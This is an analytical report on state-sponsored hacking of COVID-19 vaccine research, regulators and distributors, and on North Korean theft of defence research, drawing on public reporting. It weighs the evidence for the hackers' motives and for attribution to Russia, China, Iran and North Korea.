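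North Korean hackers also attacked health organisations for money, so an organisation's presence on a list of victims doesn't necessarily mean that they were trying to steal its research. Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues found that the pandemic had probably cut some North Korean hackers off from the regime's support, and that Andariel extorted ransoms from hospitals to pay for its operations.

**Leverage.** Western officials told Reuters that stolen information could give foreign governments a valuable strategic advantage. For North Korea this might have meant threatening to publish a company's data or disrupt its work. North Korean hackers had disrupted a company before, destroying much of Sony's computer network in 2014 in revenge for a comedy film about Kim. There is no public sign that they threatened a vaccine developer, though a company might have kept such a threat quiet. This explanation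 has the least evidence.

Andariel kept targeting health care and drug companies for longer than the other North Korean groups, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *North Korean cyber group intensifies focus on healthcare*. Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues say its job is to obtain information for weapons and for research programmes in other fields, including pharmaceuticals. They also saw it take drug and weapons research out through the same servers. They state more directly than any of the 2020 reports that North Korea stole drug research, but they did not name a victim or link the theft to COVID-19 vaccines.

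Kimsuky's behaviour looks less like routine collection, because the group suddenly began targeting drug companies and stopped about a year later. But Michael Barnhart of Mandiant told Computer Weekly that parts of the group had pursued vaccine information as a secondary objective alongside their usual work on nuclear and foreign policy.

Most plausibly, fear of the virus at home set off the surge of 2020, while Andariel's interest in drug research was older or at least more lasting. This is an inference from timing, and the regime may have had more than one motive, since it could have used a stolen file at home and also offered it for sale. Nearly all the evidence concerns which companies the hackers attacked, and a state with any of these motives would have attacked much the same ones. Knowing which files they copied would be better evidence of motive. Manufacturing instructions would point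 to production or sale, while trial results would be more useful for choosing a vaccine to import.

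## Iranian phishing of Gilead, the WHO and medical researchers

Iranian hackers targeted people working on COVID-19 several months before North Korean hackers did, and almost always tried to steal their email passwords. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any of these attempts worked. The jobs of some of the targets are known, which is rarely true of the Russian and North Korean cases, and they are the best available evidence of what Iran wanted.

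### The WHO and Gilead

The earliest known attempts, against WHO staff, began on 2 March 2020. Four people told Reuters that the hackers sent messages imitating Google's services to personal email accounts, according to Arab News' *Hackers linked to Iran target WHO staff emails during coronavirus* (2020). Reuters also found that the hackers had used the same malicious websites at around the same time to target American academics with ties to Iran. In April, Google's *Findings on COVID-19 and online security threats* corroborated the story and described the activity as consistent with Charming Kitten, which overlaps with APT42 and TA453.

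A second wave of messages began on 3 April. Claims Journal's *Hackers Target WHO by Posing as Think Tank, Broadcaster* (2020) describes two that looked like coronavirus newsletters from the BBC and one that looked like an interview request from Ilan Berman of the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington. The link in the fake request probably led to a page for stealing passwords and two-factor login codes. Ohad Zaidenberg of ClearSky attributed the messages to Charming Kitten with high confidence, because the group had used the same web domains in earlier attacks. The request came from a Gmail account in Berman's name that had also sent fake conference invitations, so the hackers seem to have reused a disguise they had created for foreign-policy experts.

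The WHO said that, as far as it knew, all the attempts had failed. This is weaker evidence about the March attempts than the April ones, because an employer sees little of what happens in its staff's personal accounts. In late May, Google's *Updates about government-backed hacking and disinformation* (2020) reported that Charming Kitten was still attacking medical professionals, including WHO employees.

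In April the hackers also sent a fake email login page to a senior Gilead executive who worked on legal and corporate affairs. Reuters found a copy of the page in the archive of a website that checks links for malicious content (Fox Business' *Iran-linked hackers targeted Gilead Sciences*). Priscilla Moriuchi of the security company Recorded Future recognised infrastructure that Charming Kitten had used before, and two anonymous researchers linked the domains and servers to Iran. Zaidenberg said the page was part of an attempt to get into the accounts of several Gilead staff, in which the hackers posed as journalists. His chief executive, Boaz Dolev, said they had posed as a senior WHO official (The Media Line's *ClearSky CEO Explains How it Foiled Iranian Hack of Gilead*). Both may be right if the hackers sent more than one kind of message.

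Gilead was an obvious target because it made remdesivir. American regulators authorised the drug for emergency use on 1 May, after preliminary results showed that hospitalised patients recovered about four days sooner with it, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firm uncovers Iran-linked attempt to hack US virus drugmaker Gilead*. The hackers approached the company before the authorisation, while other governments were also waiting to learn whether the drug worked.

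Reuters could not establish whether the attempt succeeded, whom the hackers were working for or what they wanted. Gilead declined to comment. Dolev was "quite sure" that the group had obtained information from other targets but thought it had got nothing from Gilead. He did not explain how he knew.

Iran denied both stories. A spokesman for its information technology ministry called the WHO story "sheer lies to put more pressure on Iran". After the Gilead story, Iran's mission to the United Nations said the government "does not engage in cyber warfare" and that its online activities were purely defensive. Like Russia's denials, these denials are almost no evidence either way.

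Mandiant's *APT42* (2022) describes a wider campaign against prominent people in the American drug industry between March and June 2020. To steal passwords, the hackers imitated the login pages of Gmail and Yahoo. They also posed as a real vaccine researcher at the University of Oxford, claiming to have discovered a leak of information from the target's organisation. The Gilead attempt matches this campaign in date, industry and method, so it may have been part of it, and the two should not count as independent cases.

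### When the targets changed

ClearSky had been watching Charming Kitten for four or five years when the pandemic began. Dolev said the group usually sought information from academic researchers, but that ClearSky noticed a change in January or early February 2020. He thought someone had asked the hackers to get information about COVID-19 "from wherever they can".

This date is uncertain. In the same week of May, Zaidenberg told the Israeli news site Ynet that the group had begun targeting officials dealing with the coronavirus in the past month and a half, which would mean late March. The first WHO attempts fall between the two dates. No published case supports a change as early as January, when Iran's own outbreak was not yet widely known. On 24 February, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran Struggles with COVID-19 in 2020*, a deputy health minister was still publicly disputing a report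 of 50 deaths in the city of Qom. Dolev may have seen early signs that ClearSky never published, but 2 March is a safer date for measuring how quickly Iran reacted.

The change was also only partial. ClearSky's *The Kittens Are Back in Town 3* (August 2020) listed Gilead and the WHO among the group's new targets, but also listed the Baha'i religious community and current and former American officials. That summer the hackers spent ten days trying to lure one Israeli academic to a fake webinar, sending WhatsApp messages from a German phone number and attempting to call. They posed as a Persian-speaking journalist so that an Iranian accent would not give them away. The hackers were still putting a lot of effort into their usual kind of work in the middle of the pandemic.

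Google's figures are consistent with this. It saw no overall rise in phishing by government-backed groups in the spring of 2020, and the volume fell slightly in March. The figures cover every government, so they are weak evidence about Iran, but they suggest that existing hackers were switching targets. That takes little effort for a group that steals passwords by email. Menny Barzilay, an Israeli security expert, thought the Gilead attempt was so unsophisticated that Iran's government, if it was responsible, had not used one of its leading units. So the attempt shows that someone in Iran was interested in Gilead, but not that the company was a high priority.

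### The BadBlood campaign

In December 2020 the same group tried to steal the passwords of senior medical researchers in the United States and Israel. *BadBlood*, which the security company Proofpoint published in March 2021, reported that the group targeted fewer than 25 people at several organisations, all of whom had a background in genetics, oncology or neurology.

The hackers used a Gmail account in the name of a prominent Israeli physicist to send a message with the subject "Nuclear weapons at a glance: Israel". A link led to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service OneDrive, with a PDF icon. Anyone who tried to open the document reached a fake Microsoft login page. After taking the password, the page sent the victim to a harmless document with the promised title on the real OneDrive, so the victim had little reason to suspect anything. The page apparently could not get past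 a second login check. Proofpoint could not see what the hackers did with any passwords they obtained.

The hackers probably already had the document about Israeli nuclear weapons, because it is strange bait for a cancer specialist. Proofpoint found related websites from the same month that the hackers had aimed at their usual targets, with similar documents on security policy. One of these documents was a report for the US Congress on artificial intelligence and national security. It was also bait, so it is no evidence that Iran was interested in AI research.

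Accounts of pandemic espionage often include BadBlood, but Proofpoint did not connect it to COVID-19, and none of the three specialisms is an obvious source of vaccine research. The group's interest in medicine also continued. Proofpoint's *Look What You Made Me Do* describes a June 2022 email thread in which the group wrote to a genome researcher about organ regeneration, impersonating three people, including the chief editor of *Nature Biotechnology*, to make the conversation look genuine.

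Proofpoint returned to BadBlood in *Would’ve, Could’ve, Should’ve…Did*, published in late 2022, describing it as one of a series of unusual operations. The other targets included an aerospace engineer, scholars of women's and gender studies, travel agencies in Tehran and a Florida estate agent who had sold homes near the headquarters of the US military command for the Middle East. Proofpoint judged with moderate confidence that the group was answering one-off requests from the Revolutionary Guards. If so, a few messages to researchers in some field may reflect one official's question and are not enough to establish a national priority.

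### What Iran was looking for

Theft of research is the most obvious explanation for the Gilead attempt. Iran badly needed treatments. *An overview of Iran's actions in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a first peak of around 3,200 cases a day at the end of March 2020, and by May Iran had the highest death toll in the Middle East. Moriuchi thought that even access to staff email could help Iran develop treatments. Dolev guessed that the Iranians wanted to develop their own medicine or steal someone else's.

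By August Iran was distributing its own version of remdesivir. Bloomberg's *Iran Claims It’s Using a Remdesivir Generic to Fight Covid-19* reported that state television had shown a production line at a company owned by a foundation controlled by Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. A second Iranian company, Ronak, said it could make 80,000 vials a day, according to Financial Tribune's *Remdesivir Production Line Launched*.

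Iran could have copied Gilead's drug remdesivir without hacking anyone. Gilead's patents, which are public, covered both the drug's structure and a method of making it, according to *COVID-19*, a review of drug research during the pandemic. Beximco, a Bangladeshi company without a licence from Gilead, had clearance to sell its own version by 21 May (FDAnews' *Drugmaker in Bangladesh Manufactures Generic Remdesivir*). Bloomberg suggested that Iran had worked out how to make the drug from samples, possibly ones that the WHO had supplied.

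Stolen documents might still have saved time, because a patent rarely contains everything a factory needs to know. Gilead gave its licensed manufacturers details of its production process so that they could start sooner. An executive in legal and corporate affairs probably wouldn't have had those details in their mailbox, which more likely contained contracts, negotiations and plans for who would get the drug. An important weakness of this inference is that the executive is the only recipient whose job is public. Gilead's chemists may have received the same fake page without anyone archiving it, and the hackers could have used the executive's real account to send them convincing emails.

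The executive's job fits better with an interest in supplies. That spring Gilead was negotiating licences with manufacturers in India and Pakistan, according to KFF Health News' *Gilead Reaches Out To Other Drug Companies*. In May Gilead announced a deal with five companies to make remdesivir for 127 countries. The list of countries in its *Voluntary Licensing Agreements for Remdesivir* includes North Korea but not Iran.

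Iran had good reason to worry about being left out. It was short of protective and laboratory equipment, and restrictions on bank transfers made it harder to pay foreign suppliers. The United States formally exempts medicine from its sanctions, but Karimi and Salimi Turkamani (2021) argue in *U.S.-Imposed Economic Sanctions on Iran in the COVID-19 Crisis* that the sanctions still made basic medical supplies harder to get. Advance knowledge of the licences would not have given Iran any remdesivir, but officials could have learned from it which manufacturers to approach, or that they would have to make the drug themselves. Nobody has found direct evidence that the hackers wanted this information.

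The attempts to hack the WHO look more like a search for policy information. The WHO does not make drugs, but it knew a great deal about how the pandemic was developing and what governments planned. A person close to American intelligence told Reuters that spies would value countries' response plans, news of effective treatments and the WHO's estimates of infection rates. The British and American warning of 5 May mentioned intelligence on health policy as well as research data.

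Some of the hackers may have wanted the accounts themselves. Mandiant says APT42 mainly watches people the Iranian government considers opponents, and the group often uses one stolen account to deceive the owner's colleagues or relatives. A real WHO account would have been an excellent disguise in 2020. Leaked files from the group, mostly from 2024, suggest an interest in people as well as documents. DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* describes daily reports to supervisors and logs of material the hackers passed to analysts and to human intelligence, the part of a spy service that deals with people directly.

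Access to people could explain BadBlood too. Proofpoint thought the hackers might have wanted medical research, information about the researchers' patients, or accounts to use for more phishing. Senior doctors in Israel and the United States may well treat politicians and generals, whose health would interest Iranian intelligence even without a pandemic.

The hackers who targeted the WHO were most likely after policy information. They probably chose Gilead because of remdesivir, but they were at least as likely to be after the company's plans for the drug as its chemistry. The purpose of BadBlood is unclear. The evidence that Iran was trying to steal COVID-19 research is therefore weaker than the evidence about Russia, whose hackers targeted vaccine research repositories inside victims' networks, according to the FBI. Other Iranian hackers do steal technical data, notably from aerospace firms,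 so this conclusion applies to one group and not to Iran's ambitions in general.

If this group turned to an AI lab, it would probably begin with executives, policy staff and outside academics. Their email could reveal release plans or dealings with governments and help the hackers deceive engineers, but it is unlikely to contain model weights. Iranian hackers have already approached people in neighbouring fields. In 2025, Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* described hackers who posed as assistants to technology executives or researchers and wrote to Israeli technology and cyber security specialists. The hackers used fake Gmail login pages to capture both passwords and two-factor codes.

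## Attacks on regulators, health ministries and vaccine distribution

To sell a vaccine in the European Union, a company must send its test results and manufacturing details to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. EMA was assessing several COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020, so hackers who broke into the agency could reach several companies' files. Other organisations held information that a developer might not have, such as when a government expected its doses or how they would get to clinics.

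Some of these organisations may also have been easier to break into. The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) reports that only 38 of the 65 EU bodies surveyed had an IT security plan or strategy approved by senior managers. Fewer than half of the decentralised agencies, which include EMA, had one. The auditors also warned that hackers could break into one agency through a weaker one, because EU bodies share networks and exchange information every day. They did not compare the agencies with drug companies, so it is plausible but unproven that regulators were easier to break into.

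### The breach of the European Medicines Agency

Most public accounts of attacks on vaccine developers don't make clear whether the hackers stole anything, but the hackers who attacked EMA certainly did. The agency announced the breach on 9 December 2020, the day before its head was due to brief the European Parliament on vaccine approvals. According to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020), EMA noticed that a staff member's account was logging in at unusual times. Hackers were using the account and had got past its second login check, though it was not yet clear how.

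The Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, citing people close to the investigation, later explained how the hackers got into the EMA's internal network. *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case file by the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, summarises the newspaper's account. The hackers first sent spear-phishing emails to selected EMA employees, posing as their colleagues. The emails installed malware that let the hackers read messages passing through the agency. To get into the internal network, they also needed a code from an app on an employee's phone. The intercepted messages included a zip file with a token for linking a new user's phone to the account. The hackers used the token to link their own device, and could then generate valid codes themselves.

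The second check failed because EMA had sent what was needed to set it up by email, which the hackers were already reading. They hid their internet addresses and went unnoticed for more than a month, so they had probably got in by early November.

EMA said that the breach affected only one IT application and that the hackers mainly targeted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said the hackers had accessed some documents from their vaccine's regulatory submission, which was stored on an EMA server, according to The Star's *Pfizer says some vaccine documents accessed in EMA hack* (2020). Moderna had not yet submitted a full application, but the hackers also reached documents from its preliminary discussions with EMA, according to Oakes's *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (2021). One breach therefore exposed documents from three companies,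 none of which published a list of them. All three said the hackers had not obtained trial participants' identities.

The breach did not delay any approvals, and according to EMA's *Annual Report 2021*, insurance covered all of the agency's resulting expenses.

### The leak

At the end of December, the security company Cyble found documents on a Russian-language forum that seemed to come from EMA, according to Security Affairs' *EMA*. Someone had created a profile solely to post them. EMA confirmed on 12 January 2021 that stolen documents were on the internet.

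The leak contained about 20 documents, or 900 pages, according to the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analyst's note from late January. The documents included emails by senior EMA managers, confidential reports by the agency's scientists and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech, all from the second half of November. Anonymous senders also emailed copies to journalists and academics around the world.

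One of the recipients was the medical journal *The BMJ*, whose article *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021) describes the most sensitive material. The Pfizer vaccine delivers mRNA, a fragile molecule that carries instructions to the body's cells, and it needs enough of these molecules to be intact. In an email of 23 November, a senior EMA official noted that about 78% of the mRNA was intact in the batches used for clinical trials but only about 55% in batches from the planned commercial process. EMA had raised two "major objections" with Pfizer. According to another email two days later, the latest batches were back at around 70 to 75%. EMA cleared the vaccine on 21 December, and Canada's health ministry later said that Pfizer had changed its process to fix the problem.

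These were real concerns, which made the documents effective propaganda without much alteration. On 15 January EMA said that the hackers had "manipulated" some of the correspondence. Ten days later it said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined data from different users, taken screenshots of several mailboxes and added titles, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. This is much milder than inventing emails, and accounts that simply call the documents "altered" can give the wrong impression. According to the Dutch note, EMA would not show journalists evidence of the changes because of the police investigation, so outsiders could not judge how misleading they were.

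The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik concluded that "someone clearly does not want Europeans to get vaccinated", according to Citeline's *EMA Data Hack Aimed At 'Undermining Trust' In Vaccines*. That is the most natural explanation of the leak, because a state that wanted Pfizer's manufacturing data for its own factories had no need to publish any of it. It may not explain the break-in, because the hackers published only part of what they had taken and could have kept other files for a different purpose.

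If the hackers wanted to frighten people, they had little success in the Netherlands. The Dutch analyst found that conspiracy theorists eagerly shared news of the hack, though usually without the documents, that few other people paid attention, and that willingness to be vaccinated was rising. But EMA was about to approve the AstraZeneca vaccine, and the analyst worried that the hackers might publish more when it did.

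### The accusation against Russia and China

On 6 March 2021 *De Volkskrant* blamed Russian and Chinese intelligence for separate operations against the European Medicines Agency (EMA), Reuters (2021) reported. The fullest version of the Reuters story, in The Health Master's *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator*, says Chinese spies targeted EMA in the first half of 2020, after getting in through the systems of a German university. Russian agents followed later that year, got past the second login check and stayed for over a month. Some later summaries, including CCDCOE's, merge the two operations into one attack. The leaked emails date from November, so they probably came from the operation the newspaper attributed to Russia.

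The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the Congressional Research Service ranks press reports of this kind as the weakest form of attribution. EMA declined to comment on the report. In its own later account, it named no culprit and mentioned only one breach. Reuters did not say which Russian service the newspaper meant.

The sources probably did know about the investigation, because they explained how the hackers got past the second login check, which Dutch media had described as a mystery in December. But knowing how the hackers got in doesn't establish who they were. The Russian-speaking forum is weak evidence, since anyone can open an account on one. Russian intelligence had apparently targeted an international body in the Netherlands before, which is slightly better evidence. AFP's *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (2020) reports that in 2018 the Dutch expelled four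 alleged Russian agents over an attempt to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague with equipment in a car parked at the hotel next door.

Russia also had a commercial motive, because it was promoting its own vaccine, Sputnik V, and planned to apply for EU approval. According to *De Volkskrant*, the Russian hackers were mainly interested in which countries would use the Pfizer vaccine and how much they would buy. CCDCOE suggests that Russia could have used this information to sell Sputnik V. But EMA was an odd place to look for it, since the European Commission negotiated the EU's vaccine purchases. The hackers may have hoped to find the figures in EMA's correspondence with the Commission, or the newspaper's sources may have generalised from a few searches. In December, a source told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the hackers were interested in other things, including research data,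 the approval procedure and the people involved in vaccine research.

Russia is the most likely culprit for the later breach, but the public evidence is much weaker than it was for the accusation that Britain, the United States and Canada made in July 2020. The claim about China is weaker still, because it comes only from the anonymous sources and there is no public account of what the hackers accessed.

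### The cold chain campaign

Vaccines spoil if they get too warm. The equipment and companies that keep them refrigerated from the factory to the clinic are known as the cold chain. On 3 December 2020 IBM disclosed that unknown hackers had been sending spear-phishing emails to organisations in the cold chain since September.

The hackers posed as an executive of Haier Biomedical, a Chinese maker of vaccine refrigerators. They asked recipients to quote a price for equipment for a programme run by Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, and its partners. The attachment opened as a blurred document with a login box, which sent any password entered to the hackers. Because the fake login page was inside the attachment, security researchers had no website to find and shut down.

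The targets were in Germany, Italy, the Czech Republic and elsewhere in Europe, and in South Korea and Taiwan. They included the European Commission's department for tax and customs, which could have known how vaccines would cross borders. Other targets were manufacturers of solar panels, which power vaccine refrigerators in places without reliable electricity, and petrochemical companies, whose industry supplies the raw material for dry ice. Another was a German website developer with clients in drug manufacturing and container transport. Access to its systems might have helped the hackers reach those clients, though its own information was probably of little interest.

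*The COVID-19 vaccine's global cold chain continues to be a target* (Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva, April 2021) added 44 companies in 14 countries on five continents to the known targets. The newly found emails were dated 7 to 9 September 2020, so the higher count means that the original campaign was larger than IBM had realised, not that it was still going on, as the title suggests. The count covers organisations that the hackers emailed, and IBM could not tell whether anyone had given them a password.

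IBM never identified the hackers. It suspected a state because the targets were specialised and widely spread, and it saw no clear way for criminals to make money from them. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva added that the emails mentioned specific Haier refrigerators and went out months before any of these vaccines had approval.

This reasoning is not very strong. Many of the recipients worked in sales, purchasing or finance, and criminals can use such people's email accounts to send false invoices to customers. A fake request for a quotation is a common way to steal those accounts. Most of the domains that IBM published ended in .ml, .tk or similar, which anyone could then register for free. The details about refrigerators could have come from a catalogue, and Gavi's programme had existed since 2015, so a criminal could have come across it without any interest in COVID-19. But IBM may still be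 right, because states also use cheap tools and invoice fraud doesn't easily explain why a customs department was targeted. CISA's *IBM Releases Report on Cyber Actors Targeting the COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020) circulated the findings the same day but attributed the emails only to "malicious cyber actors". The campaign shouldn't count as a known state attack, or as evidence about Russia, North Korea or Iran.

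### A health ministry

The attribution is firmer in a case that Kaspersky reported in December 2020. On 27 October, about a month after breaching a vaccine company, the North Korean group Lazarus compromised two servers at a health ministry. Kaspersky did not name the country and could not find out how the hackers got in.

The hackers used malware called wAgent, whose main part ran only in memory and so left fewer traces. They looked up user accounts and other machines on the network, then installed a second copy, disguised as an image viewer, that would start whenever the server restarted, so they evidently meant to keep their access. Kaspersky attributed the attack to Lazarus with high confidence, because wAgent installed itself in the same way as malware the group had used against cryptocurrency businesses and wrote almost identical log messages.

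Kaspersky thought that Lazarus was trying to speed up vaccine development. This explains the attack on the vaccine company better than the attack on the ministry. The ministry was less likely to have manufacturing instructions than infection figures, treatment guidelines and plans for buying vaccines, any of which could have helped North Korea plan its own response. But Kaspersky did not report what the hackers read or copied, so we can only guess at their purpose.

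### Criminal attacks

Lists of attacks on vaccine organisations often include ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. A vaccine manufacturer is an attractive target because it can pay and needs to keep production running. Such an attack is not evidence that a government wanted the manufacturer's research.

Press reports also make the opposite mistake of attributing suspected state attacks to criminals. In its coverage of the EMA breach, SecurityWeek attributed the attempts on Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and AstraZeneca to "cybercriminals", although investigators had linked them to North Korea.

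Hackers' behaviour inside a network is usually a better guide to their motive than their choice of victim. The hackers who breached EMA read email quietly for weeks, and the Dutch analyst thought that money was not their aim, or at least not their only one. Publication of the stolen files would not have shown this on its own, because ransomware groups also publish files when victims refuse to pay. Motive is hardest to judge with North Korea, because its hackers both spy and extort ransoms.

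### Stealing research and stealing information about a programme

Stolen research can help a state make its own vaccine, while information about a vaccine programme, such as who is buying, at what price and when deliveries will start, helps it negotiate, plan or compete. Reports of "vaccine hacking" rarely distinguish between the two. Much of what hackers could find at regulators, health ministries and distributors was information about the programme.

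| Information | Where hackers looked for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | EMA | They reached parts of Pfizer and BioNTech's submission, but nobody has said which parts |
| Manufacturing details | EMA | The leak included figures on the quality of Pfizer's batches |
| Prices and quantities | EMA; perhaps the cold chain | *De Volkskrant*'s anonymous sources; for the cold chain, IBM's conjecture |
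| Delivery plans | Perhaps the cold chain | IBM's conjecture from the choice of targets |
| The approval process and the people involved | EMA | NOS's anonymous source, and the leaked emails |
| Material for propaganda | EMA | The leak itself |

The health ministry is missing from the table because there is no evidence of what Lazarus wanted there.

A stolen document can serve several purposes. Rival manufacturers could have learned from the email about Pfizer's mRNA that quality might fall when they increased production, and a government waiting for doses could have learned to expect delays. The hackers, or whoever they gave the email to, used it to cast doubt on the vaccine.

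A state needs far less expertise and equipment to use information about a vaccine programme than to use the research behind it. Making an mRNA vaccine takes specialised factories and experienced staff, but a trade official can use a list of orders immediately. An attack on a vaccine programme is therefore weak evidence that the attacker meant to make a vaccine, and the same caution would apply to an attack on the organisations around an AI lab, such as government testers and cloud providers. A manufacturing process can also stay useful for years, longer than programme information such as a delivery timetable, which is worthless once the doses have arrived.

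## North Korean theft of defence, aerospace and nuclear research

North Korean hackers were stealing foreign weapons research long before they targeted vaccine research, and they have continued since. Investigators have also learned far more about what they took in the weapons thefts. For several of these thefts, the dates, the amount of data taken and descriptions of the stolen files are public. Nobody has published such details for any North Korean attack on a vaccine developer.

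### What Andariel looked for

The best-documented thefts are by Andariel, which works for the RGB, North Korea's main military intelligence agency. Mandiant has traced the group's operations to at least 2009, and the earliest targeted government agencies and defence industries. On 25 July 2024, American, British and South Korean agencies described its aims and methods in CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign*. A day earlier, a grand jury in Kansas had indicted one of its alleged members, Rim Jong Hyok.

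According to the agencies, Andariel wanted information on tanks, howitzers, warships, submarines, torpedoes and underwater drones. It also wanted information on fighter aircraft, aerial drones, missiles, satellites and radar. In the nuclear field, it sought information on uranium enrichment, waste storage, power plants and government research institutes. It targeted medicine and energy to a lesser extent.

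The most revealing items on the list concern engineering, including shipbuilding, 3D printing, metal casting and machining. The hackers also looked for design drawings and bills of materials, which list the parts and materials that go into a product. North Korea presumably wanted this information to build things, since a bill of materials or information on casting metal would be of little use to an army that only wanted to know how well a foreign tank performs. The agencies concluded that one of Andariel's chief responsibilities is to collect information that the country's nuclear and defence programmes need.

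This is an inference from the hackers' targets, as it was with vaccines, but there is also evidence from inside the victims' networks. Some of the malware Andariel used could search a victim's files for military keywords in English and Korean. Such a search is hard to explain as an accident, though a company's presence on a list of victims could be one.

The group didn't need exceptional skill. It usually got in through known flaws in web servers that the victims had not yet fixed, and the agencies listed more than 40 flaws that it had researched. The hackers often mistyped their commands, and many samples of their malware contained the phrase "Microsoft Cooperation".

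### Ransoms from hospitals

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that the group paid for some of this work with money that Rim and others extorted from American health care providers between 2021 and 2023. Rim allegedly worked in RGB offices in Pyongyang and in Sinuiju, on the Chinese border.

In May 2021 the hackers encrypted four servers at a Kansas hospital, including the one that held its X-ray images. The hospital had to cancel some appointments, and it paid the two bitcoin the hackers demanded. The hackers sent the money to two Hong Kong residents. It was then converted into Tether, another cryptocurrency, then into Chinese yuan, and withdrawn from a cash machine beside the bridge that connects China to Sinuiju in North Korea.

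Rented servers link the ransoms to the espionage. In June 2022 the hackers used bitcoin from a Colorado clinic to pay for an account that leased three of them. They had already used one to break into NASA that February, so the clinic's money cannot have paid for the start of that operation. But it may well have helped to pay for their use of another against a Massachusetts defence contractor from November. They used the third against both a Florida hospital and a Californian satellite maker on about 15 March 2022. The joint advisory also mentions ransomware attacks and espionage on the same day, sometimes against the same victim.

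An unnamed FBI official told reporters that North Korea's other hacking operations would be difficult without ransoms, according to Radio Free Asia's *US offers $10M reward for info on North Korean hacker*. That is probably an exaggeration if it refers to the whole country. The US government had seized just over $600,000 in this case by July 2024, and North Korea makes far more by stealing cryptocurrency. It is more plausible that this unit had to cover its own costs, in which case it could keep stealing research without much money from Pyongyang.

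### What the hackers took

The indictment lists eleven victims of data theft.

| Victim | Break-in | Length of access | What the hackers took |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, website of its inspector general | February 2022 | Over three months | Over 17 gigabytes |
| Satellite maker, California | March 2022 | Over a month | No details |
| Military equipment maker, Michigan | April 2022 | Seven months | No details |
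| Randolph Air Force Base, Texas | April 2022 | Over two weeks | Nearly 1 gigabyte |
| Robins Air Force Base, Georgia | April 2022 | Over ten days | Over 1 gigabyte, including staff details and passwords |
| Defence contractor, Oregon | April 2022 | Over a month | Over 3 terabytes, including some technical information on maritime and uranium-processing projects |
| Military aircraft contractor, Massachusetts | November 2022 | Several months | Over 30 gigabytes, including information on a material used in aircraft and satellites |
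| Energy company, Shenzhen, China | 2022 | Unknown | Research and development data |
| One Taiwanese and two South Korean defence contractors | 2023 | Unknown | Part or all of a store of over 250 gigabytes on tanks, fighter jets, rockets and torpedoes |

The volume of stolen data may overstate its value. The Oregon contractor lost by far the most data, but prosecutors described the technical information in it as "limited". Much of the technical material from Massachusetts dated from 2010 or earlier, though old designs can be useful to a country whose own equipment is even older. Where prosecutors gave details of the data from American victims, they described it as unclassified, although the joint advisory says that Andariel also seeks classified information. The smaller store of files from Taiwan and South Korea may have been worth more, because it contained weapons designs.

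Investigators know this much partly because of work by NASA. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA Cybercrime Sleuths Aid Nation-Wide Investigation to Expose North Korean Ransomware Scheme* describes how investigators pieced together the hackers' commands from thousands of snapshots. The commands included the password to an encrypted file that the hackers were using to steal data, so investigators could read its contents.

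No court has tested these claims. Rim remains at large, despite a reward of up to $10 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks* notes that an indictment is only an allegation. The acts prosecutors attribute to Rim by name concern money. He allegedly emailed a colleague the address of a cryptocurrency account he controlled, and the account received part of a ransom a day later. The case that Andariel stole the data is stronger than the public case that Rim was much involved in the theft. Even so, the evidence here is firmer than Microsoft's disclosure about the vaccine developers, because an indictment carries more weight than a company's report.

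### The match with North Korea's weapons plans

At a party congress in January 2021, Kim Jong Un announced a weapons plan that included a nuclear-powered submarine, spy satellites, reconnaissance drones, solid-fuel intercontinental missiles and smaller nuclear weapons. The joint advisory's list closely matches this plan, covering submarines, satellites, drones, missiles and uranium enrichment. Some of the timing also fits. The hackers broke into the Californian satellite maker 14 months after the congress, and North Korea put its first spy satellite into orbit in November 2023, after two failed attempts that year.

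But the advisory's list covers most of what a modern army uses, so it would have matched almost any plan that Kim announced. Andariel had also been hacking defence companies for more than a decade before the speech, and would probably have continued without it.

The nuclear targets are more informative, because few governments have any reason to steal information about enriching uranium. North Korea does, because it is expanding its nuclear arsenal and sanctions prevent it from buying the technology openly. It also has to make most of its own weapons, so its interest in manufacturing methods makes sense.

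### From fake job offers to drone makers

Lazarus targeted employees, whereas Andariel mostly attacked servers. In late 2019, Lazarus hackers posed as recruiters on LinkedIn to approach staff at aerospace and military companies in Europe and the Middle East. ESET called this campaign Operation In(ter)ception. ClearSky described similar attacks in 2020 as Operation Dream Job, which is now the usual name. Security companies also use Operation North Star and DeathNote for overlapping activity.

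The method the hackers used on AstraZeneca's staff in 2020 was therefore already in use against defence companies, and it remained in use after the hackers lost interest in vaccines. In October 2022 a fake Airbus job offer carried a program that ESET calls ScoringMathTea, which gives the hackers full control of a computer. ESET later found the program in 2023 attacks on an Indian technology company, a Polish defence company and a British maker of industrial automation, and in a September 2025 attack on an Italian aerospace company.

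ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025) describes attacks, starting in late March 2025, on a metal engineering company in south-eastern Europe and on an aircraft component maker and a defence company in central Europe. At least two of the three companies worked on drones. The hackers used much the same kind of fake job offer as in 2020.

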